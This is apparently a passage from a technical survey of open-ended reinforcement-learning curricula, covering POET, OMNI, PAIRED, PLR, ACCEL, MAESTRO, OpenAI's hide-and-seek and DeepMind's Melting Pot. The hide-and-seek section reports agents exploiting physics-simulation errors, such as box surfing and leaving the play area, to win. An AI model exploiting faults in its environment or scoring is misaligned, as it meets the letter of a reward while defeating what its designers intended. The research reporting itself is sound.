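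Laboratories can partly compare scores. A stored course can be rebuilt exactly, and the software is public, so other researchers could run their own walkers on the same terrain. They would still have to agree on a fixed set of courses, which POET does not provide. ANNECS is harder to compare because whether a course counts depends on the walkers the run has already produced, so the same course could add to the count in one run and be too easy in another.

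The courses contain no opponents, and a stump stays the same height however often a walker clears it. POET creates new courses between attempts in response to the walkers, but its minimal criterion removes the courses they fail most badly, the ones an adversary would choose. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out opponents because they believed that competition in a fixed setting would not be enough for open-ended learning.

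Because POET's walkers specialise, success on one course doesn't predict success on other courses from the same run, so it is unlikely to predict success outside the generator. POET therefore meets at most one of the four requirements for a strategic measure, comparability, and only in part. Its scores are useful for deciding which courses to create and which walkers to copy.

### Later use of POET's courses as a test

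Other researchers have tested agents on POET courses that the agents did not train on. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) presents ACCEL, an algorithm that trains a single walker on many courses and selects courses by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the walker's score. To compare ACCEL with POET, the researchers reconstructed six extremely challenging courses from the plots published in 2019. Success rates were low, but in nine of ten training runs the walker solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts.

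The paper calls this an imperfect comparison. POET's walkers had each learned one fixed layout, while ACCEL's walkers faced a new layout with the same settings on every attempt, which is a harder task. But one success in 100 attempts is an easy standard to meet. The researchers did not run POET's own walkers because of the computation required, so the test doesn't show how they would have done on new layouts.

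POET's difficulty thresholds were easier to reuse. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* also reports a test with 1,000 newly drawn courses for each walker, all of which met the three conditions for "extremely challenging". Walkers trained with ACCEL solved 12% of the courses on average, against 1% and 2% for two other curriculum methods. Any laboratory can draw courses this way, so results are easier to compare than those from the six reconstructed courses. The test separates ACCEL from the other methods, but it measures only walking, and two of the three scores are so close to zero that it could hardly rank weaker walkers.

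### Language models as judges and designers

Three of the four researchers who introduced POET later tried a different way of choosing what an agent should learn next. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that an agent can always find tasks that are new and learnable but not worth learning, such as laying out silverware in slightly different arrangements. Formulas for novelty tend to fail because agents find ways to score well on them without doing anything interesting. *OMNI* instead uses a language model to choose tasks worth learning, on the grounds that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

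Their main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They removed its survival element, so agents no longer had to learn tactics against enemies. There were 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that always ended in failure. One group of agents practised tasks at random. Another practised tasks on which its success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. A third group, trained with OMNI, did the same, but OMNI also used the language model GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting and cut the chance of choosing a boring task to a thousandth. The table gives the median of ten runs and counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

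| How tasks were chosen | Interesting or boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

OMNI did almost as well as a version that was told which tasks were interesting. This is good evidence that focusing on fewer tasks helps, but weaker evidence that language models can judge what is interesting in general, because the researchers had created the boring tasks as obvious repeats of the interesting ones. Similar results with combined tasks and with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", reduce this concern only a little.

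*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to design the tasks as well. One model proposes a task in words, based on similar tasks that agents have learned or failed. A model then writes the program for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. If a model judges the task interesting, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the model revises the task, perhaps making it simpler. In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model rejected one as uninteresting.

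Faldor and colleagues objected that ANNECS doesn't measure how interesting a course is, so they added a requirement that a language model must judge the new task interesting compared with those already solved. On this measure, ANNECS-OMNI, their system OMNI-EPIC did significantly better than versions without the archive of past tasks or without the interest checks. The comparison with the version without interest checks is partly circular, since that version has no preference for interesting tasks and is then scored on interest. OMNI-EPIC is also less reliable than POET at deciding whether a task is solved. POET used a fixed score, whereas people's judgements agreed with OMNI-EPIC's automatic check 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. OMNI-EPIC also still trains a separate specialist for each task, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that the specialists generalise.

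POET continues to influence work on training language-model agents and simulated robots. Four papers from 2026 cite Wang and colleagues. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* applies environment evolution to agents that work through a computer's command line, and announces future results from having one model both build the environments and learn from them. *DeliveryGym* adapts its curriculum to agents planning long tasks, *SimWorld Studio* uses a coding agent to generate training worlds, and *CODE-SHARP* evolves skills written as reward programs. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of the wider field, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe systems that adjust the difficulty of generated tasks to the agent's success rate, much as POET's minimal criterion does. They count a program that writes tasks as part of the environment, because it does not compete or cooperate with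 the agent within the task.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026) gives the environment designer a more adversarial role. Language models write both environments and policies as Python programs, and the two designers are opponents in a zero-sum game in which new environments expose weaknesses in the policies and new policies adapt. COvolve computes an equilibrium mixture of policies instead of keeping only the latest one, so that the agent doesn't forget how to solve earlier environments. Sygkounas and Hazra tested it on city driving, mazes and navigation, and report that the environments became increasingly complex. The mixture resembles Ficici and Pollack's Nash Memory and has a similar limit, because it protects the agent only against environments already written, so the designer might still write one that defeats it.

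## PAIRED and its successors: choosing levels by regret

POET's rule for accepting new courses relies on score limits specific to simulated walking. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would work in any environment. They call the general problem unsupervised environment design. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm keeps filling them in to suit the agent in training. Researchers usually call the algorithm the teacher and the agent the student, although the teacher is sometimes only a rule for sampling levels.

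### Three rules for picking a level

Suppose the teacher can choose among three mazes, and the reward for reaching the goal shrinks with every step taken.

| Level | Best possible score | Student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Level A is short, and the student has nearly mastered it. Level B has such a long route that even the fastest agent earns little reward. In level C, walls seal off the goal.

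The simplest rule, domain randomisation, picks levels at random and is indifferent among the three. A minimax teacher picks the level on which the student scores lowest. That is level C, where there is nothing to learn. A teacher that maximises regret picks level B, because the student falls furthest short there of what is possible. With $V^\theta(\pi)$ as the expected score of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$,

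$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} V^\theta(\pi^*) - V^\theta(\pi)$$

An impossible level always has a regret of zero, so this teacher has no reason to choose one. The teacher's choice also changes as the student learns. Once the student's score on level B reaches 0.25, the regret there falls to 0.05 and level A becomes the better choice.

Dennis and colleagues connect the three rules to an older problem in decision theory, how to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to treat every possibility as equally likely, Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to prepare for the worst outcome, and Leonard Savage's rule is to keep the largest regret as small as possible.

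### PAIRED's estimate of regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible score on each level, which nobody knows in a large environment. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, instead estimates regret by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the agent of interest, the protagonist. Both attempt each new level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The teacher, a third neural network, is trained to make this difference large. Because faster solutions score higher, the teacher gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

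The estimate depends on a good antagonist. If the antagonist also scored 0.1 on level B, the estimated regret would be zero and the teacher would overlook the level. Comparing the antagonist's best score with the protagonist's average also biases the estimate upward. Two equally good agents that each solve a maze half the time will usually produce a positive estimate, although neither has anything to learn from the other.

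PAIRED comes with a guarantee about where training could end. If the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and teacher are jointly a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}^\theta(\pi)$$

No other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Without the joint best response, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. They also acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

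A minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that every score falls into either a success range or a failure range, with a gap between them wider than either range. In one of their examples, with five levels and six policies, a steady policy scores 75 everywhere, which counts as success. Each of the other five policies fails on a different level, scoring 0 there and 100 on the other four. Those five do better on random levels, averaging 80, but their worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy. However, the guarantee applies to expected scores. An agent that picked one of the five at random for each attempt would have a regret of only 20 on every level but would still fail one attempt in five.

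### PAIRED on unfamiliar mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a grid of 13 by 13 free squares. The teacher placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the agents saw only a small area in front of them. After training, the protagonist from each of five runs attempted hand-made mazes it had never seen, ten times per maze. It succeeded in 40% of attempts on the Labyrinth map and 18% on the Maze map. Agents trained by a minimax teacher succeeded in 10% of attempts on Labyrinth and none on Maze, and agents trained on random levels failed every attempt on both. All three methods did well on the easiest test levels and differed clearly only on the harder ones.

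With 50 attempts per map, 18% is nine successes. The researchers also tuned the training settings for PAIRED and the minimax method on a validation set that included another maze and another labyrinth, so the tests were less novel than they appear. This affects the absolute figures more than the comparison, because both methods had the same tuning.

The teacher in these experiments is often called an adversary, a term that refers to its role in choosing levels. A finished maze contains walls and a goal, but no rival trying to stop the agent. Even in a test with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary pushed on the joints throughout the attempt, the pushes depended only on the time step, not on what the robot was doing. The minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero once it could push at full strength, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

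### Prioritized Level Replay

Training a teacher network is slow, because it places dozens of blocks before it gets any signal about whether the maze was useful. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method, PLR for short, that has no teacher network. A program generates levels at random, and PLR keeps those from which the agent seems likely to learn. At the start of each attempt it either draws a new level or replays a stored one, chosen with probability

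$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores for learning potential, and $P_C$ favours levels that PLR has not replayed for a long time. $P_C$ matters because a level's stored score describes the agent as it was when it last played that level.

PLR originally scored each level by the average error in the agent's predictions of its reward. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) replaced this score with estimates of regret, so that PAIRED's theory could apply, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They also stopped the agent from learning on newly drawn levels, which it played only so that PLR could score them. This version, robust PLR, discards half the training data if it replays levels half the time.

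Their theory explains why discarding data could help. At equilibrium, an agent that trains on regret-chosen levels a fraction $p$ of the time has a worst-case regret within $2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$ of the smallest possible, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $p$ is one half, the bound is 1, which any agent meets. At $p=1$ it is zero, which gives the same guarantee as PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues stress that they do not prove that training reaches the equilibrium.

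Across ten runs, robust PLR did significantly better than the original on the held-out mazes after 250 million steps. Well before that point, both versions had overtaken the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion steps. Random search with a good filter was therefore more effective than a trained teacher, at least in environments this small.

The second experiment used a car-racing game. The training tracks were random curves, and the test tracks were 20 replicas of Formula 1 circuits, too intricate for the track generator to produce. PAIRED did badly. Its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the protagonist learned driving habits that failed even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler over time. With replay, PAIRED did much better, but still worse than training on random tracks. Robust PLR did best, and beat an earlier leading agent for the game while using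 less than 0.25% as many training steps.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that work

PLR can only select from the levels its random generator produces, and in a large space of levels almost all of those it produces may be useless. ACCEL instead makes small changes to levels that already have high regret, much as POET mutates its courses. It starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks, measures the regret on the new level, and stores it if the regret is high. This assumes that similar levels have similar regret. Sometimes they don't, but that can also be useful, since moving one block can close a route and force the agent to explore in the opposite direction.

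*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports a test on random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt could last over 5,000 steps, more than ten times as long as in training. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR's in 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that solves any maze whose walls are all connected. They learned a procedure that works in mazes far larger than their training levels, but it is simple and may not help in mazes with detached walls.

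For walkers, the paper compares ACCEL with PLR and ALP-GMM, a method that favours levels where the agent's score is changing quickly. The table gives the share of successful attempts, averaged over ten training runs.

| Test course | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (none in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
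| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |

ACCEL is clearly ahead on four of the five courses. On the fifth, gaps, its lead over ALP-GMM is smaller than the standard error of eight points. For the walkers, starting from simple courses mattered more than editing, which suggests that part of ACCEL's advantage comes from its designers' choice of starting point rather than from regret.

### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

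The earlier levels had no opponents. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to two-player zero-sum games, where a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. An empty arena is hard against an opponent that charges straight ahead, while winding corridors are harder against a defensive one. The paper's invented example gives the student's regret against three co-players on four levels.

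| Co-player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chose the level and the co-player separately, based on average regret, would pick level 3 and co-player Z, which together give a regret of 0.4. The highest-regret combination is level 1 with co-player X, at 0.6.

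MAESTRO trains the student against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training and keeps a separate collection of high-regret levels for each copy. It usually picks the copy whose collection contains the highest-regret level, but gives every other copy a small chance so that the student doesn't forget how to beat it. It then either replays a level from that copy's collection or draws a new level and scores its regret. Ordinary self-play would make these scores out of date, because the opponent would have changed by the time a level was replayed. In theory, when both players can see everything, a student at equilibrium plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level.

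Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in LaserTag, where two players on a grid try to tag each other, and in MultiCarRacing, a two-car version of the racing game. On hand-made levels and against unfamiliar co-players, MAESTRO's agents were more robust than those trained by other curriculum methods. They could also beat specialists trained directly on the test level. Samvelyan's thesis describes these matches as cross-play, with ten training runs per method in LaserTag and five in MultiCarRacing. The matches against specialists used four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks.

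MAESTRO comes closest to a test of strategy among the methods in this family, because its agents face separately trained opponents that react during the match. But those opponents weren't trained to beat the agent under test, so winning a tournament doesn't show that an agent has low exploitability. During training, the student plays against its own earlier versions, so it prepares only for tactics it has already used. MADRID, the method behind the search for TiZero's weaknesses, uses regret to find faults in an agent that has finished training.

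### What the regret estimates track

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from one agent's experience. The agent's training algorithm includes a second network, which predicts the reward still to come from each position. The positive value loss, or PVL, averages the errors at the moments when results exceeded that prediction. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the best score the agent has ever had on the level, $R_{\max}$, with the predictions $V(o_t)$ over the $T$ steps of an attempt:

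$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

For level B in the first table, a best score of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.1 give an estimate of 0.2, which equals the true regret. If no attempt has scored above 0.1, the estimate is zero. If the agent always scores 1.0 on a level but the network predicts 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 even though the agent has mastered the level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that such errors were common. They built JaxNav, a simulation of robots that steer around obstacles using laser range readings. After PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels in the version with several robots, they examined how the two methods chose levels. From PLR's best training run, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, and compared the estimates with what they call learnability, $p(1-p)$,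 where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never does.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. On levels that end in success or failure, true regret falls as success rises, so an estimate of regret should not rise with success. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. The levels PLR had stored had an average success rate of about 85%, and ACCEL's had 94% to 97%. Their average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02, so the agent must have almost never solved most of the remaining levels.

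Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the prediction network, which has to estimate how well an attempt is going from a partial view of the world. Their simpler method, Sampling For Learnability, regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability. The average success rate on the chosen levels was 59%. The resulting agents were more robust than those trained with PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and in mazes. Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL also improved both methods, which supports the claim that their original scores were at fault.

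They did not reject regret itself. With one robot, they could tell which levels were solvable, so they trained an agent on solvable levels chosen by something close to true regret. It did about as well as their own method. When the same rule could choose from all levels, it picked unsolvable ones and performed poorly, as the minimax teacher would in the first table.

The abstract's claim that the estimates follow success rate is stronger than the slight correlation for MaxMC supports, but the contents of the stored collections are hard to dismiss. The study covers only deterministic tasks with two outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to ACCEL's walkers, whose scores are graded. Earlier maze results for PLR and ACCEL are still valid measurements of the trained agents, but there is now less reason to credit regret for the agents' success.

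Even an exact regret score can keep a student on a level where it has nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues cite other work from 2024 that found this could stall training. Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors and the agent can't see which. An agent built for that level would always open the right door, while the student can only guess, so its regret stays at one half. Learnability has the same problem, because a student that guesses evenly succeeds half the time, which gives the level the highest possible score.

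The older estimates are still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes scoring levels by the error in the agent's step-by-step predictions, which PVL is also built from. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's formula to decide which levels to replay, and calls PVL and MaxMC the typical scores.

### From curriculum to robustness test

Regret estimates and stored levels guide training, but they cannot rank agents because both are specific to one agent. Later researchers reused the levels kept out of training as tests. Several groups have used hand-made mazes in the style of PAIRED's, and MAESTRO's tests reused the Formula 1 circuits. Results are comparable across laboratories because any laboratory can run its agents on the same maps.

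Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-made test levels are chosen arbitrarily, so an average over them is weak evidence of general performance. They add that this average doesn't test the central claim of regret-based training, that agents do well in the worst solvable case. They also found that most methods now perform similarly on the hand-made mazes, so these mazes no longer distinguish well between methods.

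Their alternative measures the conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst share of cases. They draw 10,000 random levels, keep only the solvable ones, and run the agent ten times on each. They then rerun the agent on the $\alpha$% of levels where it did worst and report its average success rate in the new runs.

The second run is needed because an agent can do badly on some levels by chance. If an agent solves every level half the time, then among 10,000 levels, about ten would show no successes in ten attempts and about 98 would show one. Its success rate on the worst 1% would therefore appear to be about 9%, but a second run on those levels would give about 50%.

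With $\alpha$ at 100%, the score is the average over all levels, and the methods scored about the same in single-robot JaxNav. The agents trained for learnability did much better on the worst levels. They also did better on the worst mazes, although the methods had differed little on the hand-made set.

Two agents usually have different worst levels, so they are scored on different tests, as they are when researchers measure exploitability. This search is much weaker, however, because it only sorts a random sample. A rare kind of level that defeats the agent may not occur among 10,000 draws, and one that the generator cannot produce will never appear. The selected levels also don't respond to the agent. Even the worst 1% of mazes contain only walls and a goal, so the score measures how reliably an agent finds its way, and an agent could do well without ever having faced an opponent.

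## Hide-and-seek and Melting Pot: opponents as a source of challenge

In POET and PAIRED, an algorithm outside the contest generates the next challenge. Other research lets the agents challenge one another instead. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the general argument for this approach in their essay *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). OpenAI published its hide-and-seek experiment the same year, and DeepMind later turned the idea into a set of tests called Melting Pot.

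### The "problem problem"

The essay begins with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

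Most simulated worlds for training agents resemble the one-player game, and building a new one takes about as much work as making a video game. The essay calls this bottleneck the "problem problem". The same shortage of challenges led Wang and colleagues to develop POET, but Leibo and colleagues look to other learners for new challenges.

Their account separates a player's strategic choice, such as whether to attack or defend, from the sequence of small actions that carries it out. When one player settles on a strategy, the other player's best response is fixed, but learning to carry it out may take a long time. Once the second player succeeds, the first player's strategy no longer works, and the first player has to look for another. The new strategy changes the best response, so the second player has a new problem to learn. The autocurriculum is the resulting sequence of learning problems,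 which nobody designed.

Autocurricula also change how agents explore. In reinforcement learning, trying something new usually means giving up the reward of the best known action. In an autocurriculum, an agent can always choose what currently looks best and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because its opponents keep changing what works.

Cooperation can produce new tasks too. If a village shares a pasture, each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but the pasture is ruined if they all do it. The village can hire watchmen, but then everyone would rather someone else paid them, and someone has to check that the watchmen do their job. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such dilemma generally creates another at a higher level. Most of their evidence comes from biology and the study of human institutions, but they also cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish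 others for taking too much of a shared resource.

### When innovations accumulate

An autocurriculum doesn't necessarily keep producing new strategies. In a game with few strategies, the players should settle near a Nash equilibrium, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors they may cycle through the same strategies, as coevolving populations can.

The essay identifies two things that help. One is a very large space of strategies, as in chess or Go, where self-play seems to keep finding new ideas. The other is memory, which successful self-play programs usually get by keeping old opponents, much as the Hall of Fame did. Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard Go sequences and later abandoned some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

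Leibo and colleagues propose that humans preserve innovations through a feedback loop. A growing population competes harder for resources, which encourages invention. People copy useful inventions from one another, and these inventions support a larger population, which is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. Other animals also face competition, but they lack this long cultural memory. Leibo and colleagues answer "perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula alone can solve the problem problem, and they leave open how to build such a loop in a computer.

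### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with realistic physics. Each world had randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it. They could see only unobstructed things in front of them, but they also had a ring of range sensors.

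A match lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the match, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders' team received a reward of 1 when every hider was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. The agents trained by self-play with PPO.

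| Stage | What the agents learned | Approximate matches played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 million |
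| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box and ramp before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The sequence fits the essay's account well, since each strategy solved a problem created by the previous one. In their tests of scale, the default setup took 132.3 million matches and 34 hours on a large computing system to reach ramp defence. Runs that used a quarter of the default amount of experience or less in each training update never converged.

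Competition alone did not produce all six stages, which also depended on random levels and the training method. All six appeared even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and starting positions were random. Without walls, teams of one to three reached only four stages. With one agent on each side, they reached two, and the hiders learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields. Training also used a second network that predicted future reward and had access to the whole state of the world, including what the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to the agents' own view, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

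### Exploiting the simulation

Box surfing works because the simulation lets an agent push itself in any direction, whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore ride the box across the floor and over the wall of a fort. Hiders also found a way to leave the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited small errors in the physics calculations.

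In a related experiment, seekers tried to collect food from the middle of a room, and hiders had to protect it. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with long boxes. This strategy did not depend on any error in the physics.

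This makes it harder to say what the six stages show. Trapping the seekers is good strategy under the rules, and locking the boxes is a sensible response to surfing. But box surfing also depends on how one simulator works, and skill at it would be useless in a world with ordinary friction. An agent searching for any advantage will exploit faults in the environment as readily as its opponent's weaknesses.

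### Testing what the agents had learned

As with coevolving programs, the reward is a poor measure of whether the agents improved. The hiders' reward, for example, kept falling even after they learned surf defence, probably because a team of one or two often had too little time to lock every box. Ratings such as Elo, the system used in chess, can show that a new version beats older ones, but not whether it won through a new strategy or by using old strategies better.

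Baker and colleagues therefore built five tests with the same objects and actions as hide-and-seek but new goals. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents briefly on each test and compared them with agents trained from scratch. A second comparison group had first trained with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
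|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
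| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower to reach it |

In Object Counting, the agent's network stayed fixed and only a small added part learned to give the answer, so this test measured what the network already tracked. In the other four tests, the whole policy could change. Most results come from three training runs per method, and Baker and colleagues describe the differences as not drastic.

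They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages, and the results cast more doubt on the idea that the stages represent growing general ability. On Lock and Return, agents improved with every stage, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. But on Object Counting, first-stage agents did much better than all later ones. Performance on the two building tests had little relation to the stage. First-stage agents, which had not yet used any tools, adapted to building about as well as agents that had spent hundreds of millions of matches making and defending forts.

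Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned skills that were tangled together and hard to reuse. They think that where hide-and-seek training helped, it helped by teaching the network useful ways of representing the world. A simpler possibility is that fort building in hide-and-seek consists of habits that depend on having a seeker to escape from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because either could make a skill hard to reuse.

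All five tests have a single agent and no opponent. They can show whether competition taught an agent about objects and places, which was their purpose, but not whether it made the agent a better strategist. Testing that would have required the hiders to face seekers from other training runs, or to play a different game against an opponent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their game has a limited set of strategies and probably won't go beyond the six stages. XLand later included hide-and-seek among a much larger range of games.

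### Melting Pot: opponents as test material

The dependence between agents that creates an autocurriculum can also be used to make tests. A policy's results depend on its co-players, so each new group of co-players is in effect a new test in a familiar world. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this to produce more than 80 test situations from 21 games. Training a new set of co-players takes much less human work than designing a new game.

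The suite has four parts:

- A substrate is the physical world and its rules, without any players.
- The focal population is the group of agents under test.
- The background population is a set of agents, called bots, that the researchers trained in advance and use only for testing.
- A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and specifies how many places each group fills.

Developers can train agents on a substrate for as long as they like, but not against the bots used in testing. The agents cannot update their networks during a test. In resident mode, most of the players are focal, and the scenario tests whether they can cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often do best by adopting the bots' habits. Other scenarios fill every place with copies of one agent to show what happens when everyone behaves as it does.

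In Clean Up, the bots can change which strategy works best. Seven players collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river. Each player would rather let others do the cleaning. In one scenario the bots do almost all of it, and the focal players do best by eating. In another, two bots clean only while at least two other players are cleaning, so the focal group must first send two of its members to the river. Once the bots have joined in, one of those two can leave. The map and rules are identical in both scenarios, but an agent that always eats does well only in the first.

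The designers usually made a bot by rewarding an agent for particular events, such as picking up one type of item, and then checking its behaviour over 10 to 30 matches. When one reward was not enough, they trained several simple behaviours and combined them with scripted rules. A bot can test a skill in other agents without having that skill itself. In one substrate, pairs of players must trust each other to guard two entrances to an orchard and not pick it bare. The designers couldn't train agents to do this reliably, so they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples on its own side, which made it a good partner for any agent able to trust it.

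### Scoring one scenario

The main measure is the average reward of the focal players:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of focal players and $R_i$ is the total reward of focal player $i$ in a match. The bots' rewards do not count. Adding everyone's rewards together would be useless in a zero-sum game, where the total is always zero. To compare scenarios with different reward scales, Leibo and colleagues convert the average into a score between 0 and 1:

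$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}{\bar R_{\text{best}}-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The best and worst values come from all the agents tested on the scenario, two of which are included to set the scale. One acts at random, and the other, the exploiter, trains against the scenario's bots, which ordinary agents are not allowed to do.

In Stag Hunt, for example, eight players walk around picking up items that stand for hunting stag or hunting hare, then interact in pairs. Two stag hunters earn 4 each. A hare hunter earns 2 whatever the other does, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing. The items a player carries determine its strategy, so three stag items and one hare item count as 75% stag. Against a pure hare hunter, that player earns $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and the opponent earns 2. The player who earns less is then out of the game for 200 of the match's 1,000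 steps.

In one scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots that mostly hunt hare, so it should hunt hare too. The table gives the average reward when agents from the same training run play together, the reward among the hare hunters, and the score calculated from that second reward. A3C, V-MPO and OPRE are training algorithms, and only OPRE was designed for games with several agents. "Prosocial" versions train every agent on the group's average reward instead of its own.

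| Agent | Reward with its training partners | Reward among hare hunters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 29.8 | 28.6 | 0.51 |
| OPRE | 29.5 | 26.4 | 0.47 |
| V-MPO | 26.8 | 20.8 | 0.37 |
| Prosocial A3C | 26.0 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 25.4 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Exploiter | – | 54.4 | 1 |
| Random | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 |

Prosocial OPRE performed best of the methods with its training partners but nearly worst with unfamiliar co-players. A researcher who saw only the training results would have chosen the wrong method, which is the strongest argument for testing with unfamiliar co-players too.

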